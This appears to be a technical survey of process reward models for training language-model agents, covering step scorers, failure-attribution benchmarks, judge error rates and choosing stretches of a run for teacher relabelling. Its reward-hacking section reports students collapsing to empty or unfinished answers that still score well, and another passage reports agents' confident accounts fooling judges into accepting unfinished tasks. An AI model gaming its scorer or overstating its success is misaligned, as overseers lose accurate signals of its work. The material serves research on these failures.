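Suppose opening `invoice.py` scores 1.0 and opening `cart.py` scores −1.2. The difference is 2.2, so the model gives `invoice.py` a 90% chance of being the better choice. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right choice. If `invoice.py` is right, the loss is 0.11. If the two scores were equal, it would be 0.69.

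Scores of 6.0 and 3.8 would give the same 90%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and a rule such as "relabel everything below 0.25" has no clear meaning until someone has calibrated the scores against known cases.

Choudhury expected pairwise training to be easier, reasoning that it is simpler to compare an action with its alternatives than to score it on a universal scale. Each training pair contained two actions from the same state whose estimated values differed by at least a set margin. The two kinds of training led to similar success rates. Choudhury suggests this may be because pairwise training must discard every state the student visited only once, which leaves much less data.

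Pairs also discard the size of a difference. With a margin of 0.1, a pair of actions worth 0.65 and 0.15 gets the same label as a pair worth 0.30 and 0.18. And comparing two actions at step 3 doesn't show how step 3 compares with step 7. A scorer trained on such pairs can rank the student's options at one point in a run, but a developer needs to compare different points to find the weakest stretch to send to a teacher.

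### Step scores from probability ratios

Yuan and colleagues obtain step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions marked right or wrong. They define the reward for a complete solution $y$ as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\pi_\phi$ is the model after it, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes $r(y)$ high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the reward is too, and each step's score is its share of that sum. No one has to label the steps, which is why this is called an *implicit* process reward.

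The student gave the three tokens in the command to open `invoice.py` probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. If training on outcomes raises the middle probability to 0.6 and leaves the others alone, the log-ratio is log 3 ≈ 1.10. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, the step scores +0.055. If the probability of `cart` in the same position falls from 0.7 to 0.35, opening `cart.py` scores −0.035.

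These scores measure a form of progress. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the scores up to step $t$, and let $y_{\le t}$ be the solution up to that point. Averaging $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all the continuations that the reference model might write gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right] = \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = e^{q_t/\beta}$$

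The second equality holds because the probabilities of all continuations under $\pi_\phi$ add up to 1. So $q_t$ is an average of the final reward over possible continuations, with extra weight on the best ones. A large $\beta$ brings it close to the plain average, like a soft label, and a small $\beta$ brings it close to the maximum, like a hard label. The score of a step is the change in $q_t$.

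This equation holds for any pair of models, even a pair that has learned nothing about mathematics. It guarantees only that the step scores agree with the model's own reward for the whole solution, not that this reward tracks correct answers or that the model has found the step responsible. In practice, the scores were better at choosing among 64 candidate solutions to a problem than Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

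Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method is called iStar, and an earlier version went by the name OPRL. The score of an action is

$$r_\phi(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student as it was before the current update. The scorer trains on pairs of runs at the same task, a better one $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$. Liu and colleagues show that the loss amounts to a Bradley–Terry model of whole runs:

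$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\left(\sum_t r_\phi(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t r_\phi(s_t^-, a_t^-)\right)$$

The loss constrains only the two sums, so within a single pair, the better run's higher total could come from any of its steps. The scorer can learn which steps deserve credit only from many pairs in which good and bad steps occur in different combinations.

Liu and colleagues add the standardised step scores to the advantage from the final result. They tested this on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. An agent with 7 billion weights succeeded 77.4% of the time when trained with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, and 86.5% when iStar was added. Plain GRPO reached 80.1%. In a separate comparison with one run per version, scoring individual tokens gave 82.0% and scoring whole steps gave 89.1%, probably because token scores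 are too noisy over a long run.

Zhang lists the lack of an explicit reward model as an advantage of iStar, but iStar still has to train a second language model alongside the student, which takes up memory. On pass-or-fail tasks, it also can't form a training pair from a group of attempts that all failed.

### A judge trained only on final results

A language model can also read a run and write down which steps were wrong. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use a method called TIPS to train such a judge without checking whether its step labels are right. The judge reads a problem and a complete solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final result is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything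 the judge wrote, including the step labels. If checking steps carefully leads to better predictions, training should make careful checking more common.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. This training raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, using just 3,200 solutions with known results. The paper's version of Yuan and colleagues' implicit method, on a closely related model, scored 26.7 with the same number of solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. The implicit method had done well at choosing between whole solutions, so its low scores here suggest that an implicit scorer can recognise a good solution without being able to locate the error in a bad one.

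The gains were much smaller on agent runs. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, the share of runs in which the judge found the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, to between 45% and 49%. Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the difference with a lower bound on how much information about the steps the judge's reasoning must contain. Let $Z$ be the reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true result, and $N$ what the judge can tell from the run before it reasons. If the judge's verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

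$$I(Z; Y \mid N) \;\ge\; H(D \mid N) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, N)$$

The first term on the right is the judge's initial uncertainty about the result, the second is the entropy of its error rate, and the third is the uncertainty about the result that would remain given which steps were valid. With an initial uncertainty of 1 bit and an error rate of 10%, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, valid steps nearly always lead to a right answer, so the third term might be 0.2 bits, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. An agent can take eight valid steps and still fail because it never opened the right file. If that raises the third term to 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

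The first term can shrink as well. In the invoice run, the test fails at step 5, and the agent makes one more edit and submits without testing again. A judge could guess the result from this ending without finding where the trouble began. One weaker model in the mathematics experiments showed a similar pattern. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its step labels got better at first and then worse. Written reasoning was also essential. A version that wrote only labels gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, while the same model with reasoning gained 13.9.

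### Judges that need no labels

Some scorers are trained without step labels or final results. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a mathematical solution and read the probability a language model assigns to each sign. The most probable position for the first minus sign is the predicted first error. They then train a scorer to agree with these predictions, which are made over several solutions at once. This improved accuracy at finding the first error by up to 15 points over the same model judging one solution at a time. They tested the method only on mathematics.

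An agent's environment offers more to go on, since it responds to every action. In OpenClaw-RL, the system whose scorer Karten and colleagues cite, a judge reads an action together with what came back and votes +1, −1 or 0. Wang and colleagues took three votes per action for agents that operate a graphical interface and one vote elsewhere. For these agents they add the average vote to the outcome reward:

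$$\text{reward}_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where $o$ is the outcome reward and $r_i$ is one of $m$ votes. Voting helps if the judge's errors are random. With two possible answers and independent votes that are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. Three votes from one model will often share a mistake, though, and the gain is then smaller.

An agent that calls tools to solve mathematical problems scored 0.25 with the votes added and 0.19 with the outcome reward alone. An agent for graphical interfaces scored 0.33 and 0.31. The second difference is small, and that agent was tested on the same tasks it was trained on.

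Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, report much larger gains from a method called DM-PRM. Their scorer is Jev 1.13, a commercial *decision model* that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text. They give it the task, the log of a finished run and one question per step: did this step make progress toward completing the task? The probability of "yes" is the score $p$, which they convert into a credit:

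$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all steps of all attempts at the same task. The student's advantage at that step becomes the GRPO advantage plus $w \cdot c$, where $w$ is a weight. If $\mu = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, a step scoring 0.37 gets a credit of +1.1, and a step scoring 0.06 gets −0.45. Steps still get credits when every attempt in a group fails, which happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 on WebShop.

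They trained a student with 1.5 billion weights on each benchmark:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

The ALFWorld figures are averages over three runs of each method, and the improvement appeared in all three. The WebShop gain of 13.1 points warrants some caution because most of the shopping goals in that test also occur in training. On goals the students had not seen, DM-PRM reached 77.0% and GRPO 69.2%, with one run of each. Scoring a complete ALFWorld training run cost less than $20.

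Fan, Zheng and colleagues didn't fine-tune the decision model for either task, but they don't know what its original training data contained. Their instructions to it include a lot of knowledge about both tasks. On ALFWorld, the question lists what counts as progress, such as opening a place that the agent hasn't searched, and what doesn't, such as handling an object the task doesn't need. A developer would have to do the same for code repair, where useful steps are harder to list. They also cut each ALFWorld observation in the log to 400 characters, a limit that would remove most of a source file.

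The scale of the scores caused a problem on WebShop. In the first round, searching had an average score of 0.46 and buying had 0.08, because an untrained agent nearly always buys the wrong thing. With the credit above, a trial agent learned to avoid buying, and its purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three updates. Fan, Zheng and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases. A loop that relabels low-scoring steps could have the same problem, because a single cut-off would send the teacher almost every purchase and hardly any searches, however poor the searches were.

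### How much of the run the scorer reads

The scorers differ in how much they know about what happened after a step:

| Scorer | What it reads besides the action |
|---|---|
| AgentPRM, iStar | The history before it |
| OpenClaw-RL | What came back immediately after it |
| TIPS | The whole run |
| DM-PRM | The whole run and whether it succeeded |

The consequences of a step often appear late. When the agent edits `cart.py` at step 4, the environment returns "File saved", which gives a judge like OpenClaw-RL's no evidence of a problem. When the agent runs the test at step 5, it fails again, and the judge may then mark down the test run, even though running the test was sensible. A scorer that reads the whole run can trace the failure back to the edit. It can also detect that the agent never opened `invoice.py`, which no single observation shows.

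A scorer that is shown how the run ended may also just score each step by that result. It might mark down good steps because the run failed and approve useless ones because it succeeded, which is the fault in outcome rewards that step scores are supposed to correct. Fan, Zheng and colleagues checked for this on ALFWorld. The kind of step, such as visiting a new place or repeating an action, explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the result of the run explained 7%. Actions with no effect scored equally low in successful and failed runs.

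They report no such check for WebShop, where the risk is greater because the instructions tell the model to use the result. If the purchase succeeded, the model should treat the product and selected options as correct. This is sound for shopping, where a successful purchase proves that the product was right, but it would be less sound for code, where a run can pass the tests despite several pointless edits.

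A scorer that sees the rest of the run can also mark an action as a mistake when the agent had no way of knowing better. At step 3, the search results listed two files and gave no reason to prefer either. The scorer may still give the choice of `cart.py` a low score because later steps show that it was the wrong file. Training the student to open `invoice.py` at that point may teach it where the fault was in this codebase without making it any better at finding faults in others. The low score at step 4 is more useful because the student had read `cart.py` by then and could have seen that nothing in it needed changing.

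## How often step scores are wrong

Gemini-3-flash scored the steps of the Pokémon runs. Other researchers have tested it and many other models on different runs, comparing the models' judgments with step labels from people who read those runs. In some tests the model had to find the one step that caused a failure, and in others it had to judge every step.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

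*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early test containing 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the *decisive* step in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The decisive step can be hard to identify. In the invoice repair, one expert might blame the opening of `cart.py` at step 3 and another the edit at step 4. Before discussing their labels, the three experts were unsure about 15–30% of them.

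Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading one step at a time worked best, but it found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. That figure averages the results for short and long logs, with and without the task's correct answer. On the short logs, which have at most ten steps, GPT-4o was right about 13% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with 19% for a random guess. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

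Results on this test have improved a lot since then. *FALAT* (June 2026) searches for the mistake by tracing which steps depend on which. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a plain prompt.

| Model or method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
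| GPT-4o, one step at a time, without the answer | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as tested in *FALAT* (2026) | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The best models now find the exact step in about half of the short logs and more than a third of the long ones. The order of the newest models means little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages appear to come from only 28 long logs, so the gap between 25.0% and 39.3% would be four logs. Small open models scored between 0% and 11% on the long logs, far below the newest models, though Zheng and colleagues call the difference modest and doubt that size alone will solve the problem.

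Accuracy also depends on how a developer uses the model. On AgentErrata, another set of failed runs, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compared a single prompt with a method that first summarises the agent's behaviour and then weighs competing explanations. The single prompt found the right step in 2–4% of runs, compared with 28–31% for the structured method.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that small models can locate a mistake even when they don't name the right step. A 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model named the right step in at most 14% of short logs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations picked it in 48%. The classifier may also have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a log the labelled mistake tends to fall. Either way, it needs labelled failures to train on.

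A guess that is a few steps off may be good enough for choosing a window. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues also accepted guesses within five steps of the correct step on the long logs, GPT-4o's best result rose to 43%. However, a random guess in a 29-step log would land that close about a third of the time, so most of this improvement comes from the looser rule.

### Judging every step

A loop that relabels several parts of a run needs a judgement on each step. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on tasks such as web research, tool use and customer service. Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

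Gemini-3-flash, the scorer in the Pokémon loop, came first among 20 judges. With extended reasoning, it matched the experts on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Without extended reasoning, its first-error accuracy fell to 55.0%. An open Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched the experts on 55.9% of steps and had a first-error accuracy of 38.9%. These results suggest that Karten and colleagues chose a good scorer, though none of the tasks resembles a long game played from screenshots.

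The labels follow a rule that is poorly suited to relabelling. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the invoice run, that might include the sensible test at step 5. A scorer that followed the rule perfectly would then send that step to the teacher, which would probably rerun the test too.

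In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing two actions in the same situation. Each of their 984 cases pairs a correct tool call with a plausible wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 chose correctly in 74.4% of cases. A 4-billion-parameter scorer that they trained for tool use with reinforcement learning reached 78.6%, though some of the test tasks came from the same sources as its training data. Four scorers built for mathematics or web browsing got between 49% and 53%, so a scorer built for another domain may be no better than guessing.

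On cases from one source, a function-calling benchmark, GPT-5 and two other commercial models scored only 41–46%. In one example, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder. The right action changes directory first. The wrong action passes file paths to `cp`, which would work on most computers but not in this simulated file system, so a judge that relies on general knowledge of `cp` will choose it. Some of the labels may also be wrong. GPT-5 was on the panel of models that checked the pairs, and it's odd that it would approve pairs and then fail them. The panel had to say whether a named action was better than the other, and that wording may have encouraged agreement.

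The closest match to Pokémon is a test of agents that operate computers through screenshots. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labelled all 5,634 steps in 278 runs and found only about 500 wrong. A judge that never flagged anything would be right on 91% of steps, so *SeekJudge* reports *recall*, the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Its strongest system, which combines two large models, had 43.0% recall and 48.7% precision. An earlier judge running on GPT-5-mini had 30.6% recall and 49.5% precision. The test deliberately included runs whose outcome was hard to read from the screenshots, so these figures are probably worse than a developer would see on ordinary runs.

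### Where the errors come from

Scorers that learn from sampled continuations start with noisy labels. With eight continuations sampled before the invoice agent opens `cart.py` and eight after, the two success counts will be equal 22% of the time, and the later count will be higher 20% of the time. So about four in ten labels would show no harm, even though the step was harmful. Training on many similar steps averages out some of this noise, but it helps little with rare kinds of mistakes.

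Prompted judges like Gemini-3-flash don't have this problem, but the agent's own account of its work can mislead them. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on judging whether 1,019 computer-use runs had succeeded. The best was right 89.7% of the time, but only 69.7% on a subset of hard cases. In two-thirds of all errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. Changing which screenshots the judges saw changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts.

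Sun and colleagues infer that judges rely more on the agent's account than on what the screen shows, so an agent that confidently reports success can fool them. The evidence is indirect. When they removed the agent's reasoning but kept its actions, the judges' accuracy fell by 1.8 points, so the reasoning helped on average. It does harm in runs where the agent is confident but wrong. The judges were also scoring whole runs. A judge of single steps could make the same mistake with the Pokémon player who argues clearly that the exit is north and walks into a wall.

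Using more judges helps little, because they tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of Sun and colleagues' top three judges beat the best single judge by about a point.

Long histories cause errors even when the judge has the evidence it needs. Wan and colleagues gave a judge the one screenshot that settled the question, and its accuracy fell as they added others from the same run. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the errors come from competing evidence and not from length alone.

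Some scores also drift upward as a run gets longer. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a scorer that reads part of a coding agent's run and predicts whether the final code will pass. Its average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, even though both averages covered the same runs with the same outcomes. Its prediction loss at step 100 was 3.51, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 every time. The scorer may still rank runs well at the same step, but a single cut-off for the whole run would flag mostly early steps, whatever their quality.

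Mistakes are hardest to score when their effects appear late. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the term *downstream contamination* for cases where later steps inherit an early mistake and look worse than the mistake itself. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example from Who&When. An agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The experts blamed step 16, but a scorer that looks at each step separately is most likely to flag step 19, where the error is visible.

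Good steps can take just as long to show their value. *Before the Rollout Ends* looked at the files changed in the correct repair and counted how many of them the agent had touched so far, across 500 software repairs. This count predicted success only weakly, and not at all before about step 20. Knowing whether the agent had found `invoice.py` would therefore be little help in scoring an early step. Fan, Chen and colleagues found that judges had most trouble with neutral steps, such as a search whose results may or may not prove useful, and often marked them as correct.

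### What a flag is worth

The share of flagged steps that are truly bad depends on how common bad steps are. Suppose 10 of every 100 steps are bad, and a scorer catches 70% of those but also flags 15% of the good steps. It flags 7 bad steps and 13.5 good ones, so only 7 of the 20.5 flagged steps, or 34%, are really bad. In general, if $b$ is the share of bad steps, $h$ the share of bad steps the scorer catches and $f$ the share of good steps it wrongly flags,

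$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

The share of bad steps varies enormously between runs. Here is the same invented scorer applied to the shares of wrong steps that Fan, Chen and colleagues found:

| Runs | Wrong steps | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling, successful | 3.8% | 16% |
| Function calling, failed | 31.9% | 69% |
| Web research (GAIA), failed | 62.6% | 89% |

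A real scorer's hit and false-alarm rates would vary between kinds of run, and the labelling rule raises the shares for failed runs. Even so, flags in failed runs are much more likely to be correct than flags in successful ones. Precision also falls as the student improves, because bad steps become rarer while false alarms continue.

The scorer is still useful even though only 34% of the steps it flags are bad. A developer would have to send the teacher 70 randomly chosen steps to include 7 bad ones, compared with 20.5 steps flagged by the scorer.

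Wan and colleagues' strongest judge had a different balance of errors. Going by its figures, it wrongly flagged only about 4% of good steps but missed 57% of bad ones. Which balance is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does once the flagged steps go to a teacher.

A false alarm wastes a call to the teacher. If the teacher writes the action the student already took, the student learns little. If the teacher writes a different but equally good action, training changes the student's behavior without improving it. A false alarm harms the student only if the teacher also makes an error and replaces a good action with a worse one.

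When the scorer misses a mistake, the teacher doesn't correct it. If the developers train the student only on relabelled steps, its behaviour in that situation stays the same. If they also train it to copy its own high-scoring steps, the missed mistake becomes an example to imitate. Misses do more harm when they follow a pattern. A scorer that misses a random half of the bad steps will eventually catch most kinds of mistake, but one that always gives high scores to confidently explained steps will leave the mistakes in them uncorrected in every iteration.

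The scorer can also flag a later symptom instead of the original mistake. If it flags step 7 of the invoice run and misses step 3, the teacher can still write the command to open `invoice.py`. The student did reach that situation, so the example validly teaches it how to recover, but not how to avoid the detour. The low exact-step figures on Who&When therefore overstate the harm to relabelling.

Scores with error rates like these can also help in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues trained an agent to edit slides with a small version of their judge that had 33.1% recall and 44.5% precision. Adding the judge's average step score to the reward for the whole run raised success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. This is only one comparison, and repeated runs in their experiments varied by about two points.

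### Reward hacking

Errors become more dangerous when training rewards the student for high scores. The student then learns whatever raises the score, including actions the scorer overrates. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In AgentPRM, Choudhury trained an agent on the household tasks of ALFWorld, using a scorer trained on 10,000 runs. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its average process reward kept rising. Choudhury then trained several scorers on different parts of the data to see whether an ensemble could expose the problem, but all their scores rose too. Only the success rate showed the decline, and measuring it requires running the tasks and checking the results.

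Gadetsky and colleagues used a scorer trained on human step labels to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, writing empty or nearly empty answers that the scorer still rated at about 0.65. The reward for a solution was roughly its lowest step score, so a solution with fewer steps had fewer chances to lose points.

Their unsupervised scorer did better. Two mathematics models trained on its scores alone without collapsing, but after about 100 updates a general-purpose model of the same family learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, left both unsolved and received a score of 0.99. The score was accurate for that step, but training rewarded correct steps when the aim was a finished solution. An agent could similarly learn to keep rereading files instead of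 finishing its task, much as the shopping agent trained with DM-PRM began to avoid purchases.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer to find out why the first two failed differently. They used the ordinary supervised method, with labels from the unsupervised scorer. The student stopped giving empty answers and learned to write its whole solution as one long step, so the labels seem to determine which weakness a student learns to exploit. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably delay the collapse.

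### Selecting with a score instead of maximising it

The relabelling loop uses the score only to choose training data. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $c$ the cut-off and $\tilde a_t$ the teacher's action, a simple form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t:\, r_t < c} -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t \mid s_t)$$

With this loss, a high score never makes the student more likely to repeat an action. If the student wrote an empty answer and the scorer gave it 0.65, the loop would not correct it, but the loss would not make empty answers more common. The rapid collapses that Gadetsky and colleagues saw are therefore much less likely here.

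A slower problem remains, because the loop removes the mistakes that the scorer can see and leaves the rest. Suppose a student makes 10 mistakes per 100 steps. Five are obvious, such as malformed commands, and the scorer catches 90% of them. The other five are well-argued wrong turns, and it catches 10%. Suppose also that each iteration eliminates half of the mistakes it catches, so obvious mistakes fall by 45% and wrong turns by 5%:

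| | Obvious mistakes | Wrong turns | Total | Mistakes the scorer catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| After five iterations | 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

The student now makes 59% fewer mistakes, but the number the scorer detects has fallen by 88%. The scorer now detects only 15% of the remaining mistakes. Further iterations would bring little progress, even though the scores would look excellent.

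Developers can also bring back the pressure to score well by using the scores elsewhere. If they keep the student version with the highest average score, or discard teacher corrections that score poorly, they favour whatever the scorer overrates. In the Pokémon experiment, one version of the offline GRPO warm-up applied this pressure directly by training the student to raise its scores from Gemini-3-flash.

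The argument for relabelling is based on the form of the loss, and none of these studies tests it. A fair test would train the same student with the same scorer twice, once by reinforcement learning and once by relabelling, and compare the scores with the true success rate throughout training.

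## Choosing the windows to relabel

After scoring a rollout, the developer must decide which steps to send to the teacher. Karten and colleagues sent low-scoring windows. They also varied the "shard-window size" between some runs, a term that could mean the number of steps in a window or the amount of past data they kept. Because this is unclear, this section uses an invented example to show the details of the choice.

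### Window length and overlap

Suppose a developer divides a 256-step rollout into windows of 16 steps and starts a new window every 8 steps. With $T$ steps, length $w$ and stride $d$, the number of windows is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{T - w}{d} \right\rfloor + 1 = \frac{256 - 16}{8} + 1 = 31$$

The windows cover steps 1–16, 9–24, 17–32 and so on up to 241–256. Every step is in two windows, except the first eight and the last eight. Because of the overlap, any bad stretch of up to nine steps fits inside at least one window. If the windows were back to back, even a two-step mistake could be split between two of them.

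Overlapping windows also create duplicates. A very bad step at 104 can put both windows 89–104 and 97–112 on the list. If the developer doesn't merge them, the teacher answers 32 requests about 24 different steps, and the eight shared steps count twice in training.

A longer window is more likely to include both a mistake and its visible effect, such as the edit to `cart.py` and the test that fails afterwards. But it also includes more steps that needed no correction. If only one step in a 16-step window was wrong, the teacher also rewrites the 15 steps that were fine, and could make any of them worse.

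### Mean, minimum and first drop

The developer also needs a rule for turning 16 step scores into one window score. Here are three windows with invented scores:

| Steps | What the player does | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33–48 | Wanders around a cave | 0.40 sixteen times | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 97–112 | Crosses a route quickly but throws away a useful item | 0.80 fifteen times, 0.05 once | 0.75 | 0.05 |
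| 201–216 | Heads for an exit, then turns back | 0.80 eight times, 0.30 eight times | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If the developer can relabel only one window, ranking by mean score selects the cave window, and ranking by minimum score selects the window with the discarded item. A rule based on the worst step would tend to miss aimless play like that in the cave, where no single step is bad enough to stand out. A rule based on the mean would tend to miss a single disastrous step, because one such step among 16 lowers the mean by only 0.05.

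The minimum is also much more sensitive to scoring errors than the mean. If a scorer gives very low scores to 15% of good steps at random, a window of 16 good steps has a $1 - 0.85^{16} \approx 0.93$ chance of containing at least one very low score. At a rate of 4%, the chance is still 0.48. Averaging reduces random errors, so a typical error of 0.2 per step shrinks to 0.05 over 16 steps. It doesn't reduce errors that the steps share, such as extra credit for confident reasoning.

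Both rules can select the end of a failed run when the trouble started much earlier. The invoice repair had scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With windows of three steps, steps 6–8 have both the lowest mean (0.23) and the lowest minimum (0.1), though the agent first went wrong at step 3. A *first-drop* rule looks for the earliest sharp fall:

$$t^* = \min\{t : r_{t-1} - r_t > \delta\}$$

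With $\delta = 0.5$, this rule selects step 3, where the score falls by 0.7. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) also corrects the earliest error. The rule suits a short task with one decisive mistake. In a long game, the student may recover and go wrong again several times, so the developer would have to restart the search after each recovery. A rollout that begins with the player lost in a cave may have no drop in score.

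### A fixed cut-off or a fixed share

With a fixed cut-off, the teacher relabels fewer windows as the student improves. For example, 20 of the 31 windows might fall below the cut-off in the first iteration and only 3 in the tenth. This is sensible if the scores mean the same thing throughout. But the best stretches of the Pokémon runs had average rewards of only about 0.40, so with a cut-off of 0.40, the teacher might have had to relabel around half the windows even in those stretches.

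A fixed share, such as the worst 20%, sends six windows to the teacher every time. That makes costs predictable and works even if the scores are too high or too low overall. In the first iteration, however, it leaves 14 weak windows uncorrected, and in the tenth it sends three acceptable ones. A developer could combine the rules by relabelling windows below the cut-off, up to six per iteration.

Neither rule corrects for scores that depend on the kind of action or the point in the run, such as the low scores for purchases on WebShop. The developer would still need to rank each step against others of its kind before combining the scores.

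### What selection saves

If the teacher answers one request per step, relabelling the whole rollout takes 256 calls, while relabelling six separate windows takes 96. If a scoring call costs a fifth as much as a teacher call, scoring every step adds the equivalent of about 51 teacher calls. The total is then 147, about 43% less than relabelling the whole rollout. If the two calls cost the same, relabelling everything without scoring would be cheaper.

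One scoring call per window would add only about as much compute as six teacher calls. But the scorer would have to judge 16 steps at once, and its longer input would probably increase the compute per call.

### Choosing turns in hindsight

A model can also read a finished run and identify the turns that need correction, without scoring the others. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a slowly updated copy of the student for this. The copy reads a failed run and identifies up to three faulty turns, with a correction of a few sentences for each. It then acts as the teacher, assigning new probabilities to the tokens of the student's action with the correction added to its input. Training moves the student towards those probabilities on the chosen turns only.

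They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on two benchmarks. BFCL v3 tests function calling over several turns, and AppWorld tests tasks across simulated apps. These are average success rates over four attempts per task:

| Method | Turns it trains on | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | All, with one reward per run | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO | All turns of failed runs, with one general correction | 30.8% | 9.7% |
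| OpenClaw-RL | All, with a reward and a hint for each turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| HINT-SD, one turn | The first faulty turn | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| HINT-SD, several turns | Up to three faulty turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Training on a few turns beat training on all of them by a wide margin, and repeated runs varied by less than one point. But the methods differ in more than the choice of turns. SDPO puts its correction at the start of the run, where it may fit later turns badly, and OpenClaw-RL adds rewards and evaluates each turn by its immediate result. Yeo and colleagues did not test correcting randomly chosen turns, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the turns well.

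A separate test gives better evidence about the choice of turn. It replayed failed runs up to the chosen turn, inserted the correction and let the student continue. On BFCL v3, this raised the success rate by 8.7 percentage points over continuing without the correction. The same correction at the start of a fresh run raised it by only 2.7 points. On AppWorld, the gains were 2.2 points at the chosen turn and 0.4 points at the start.

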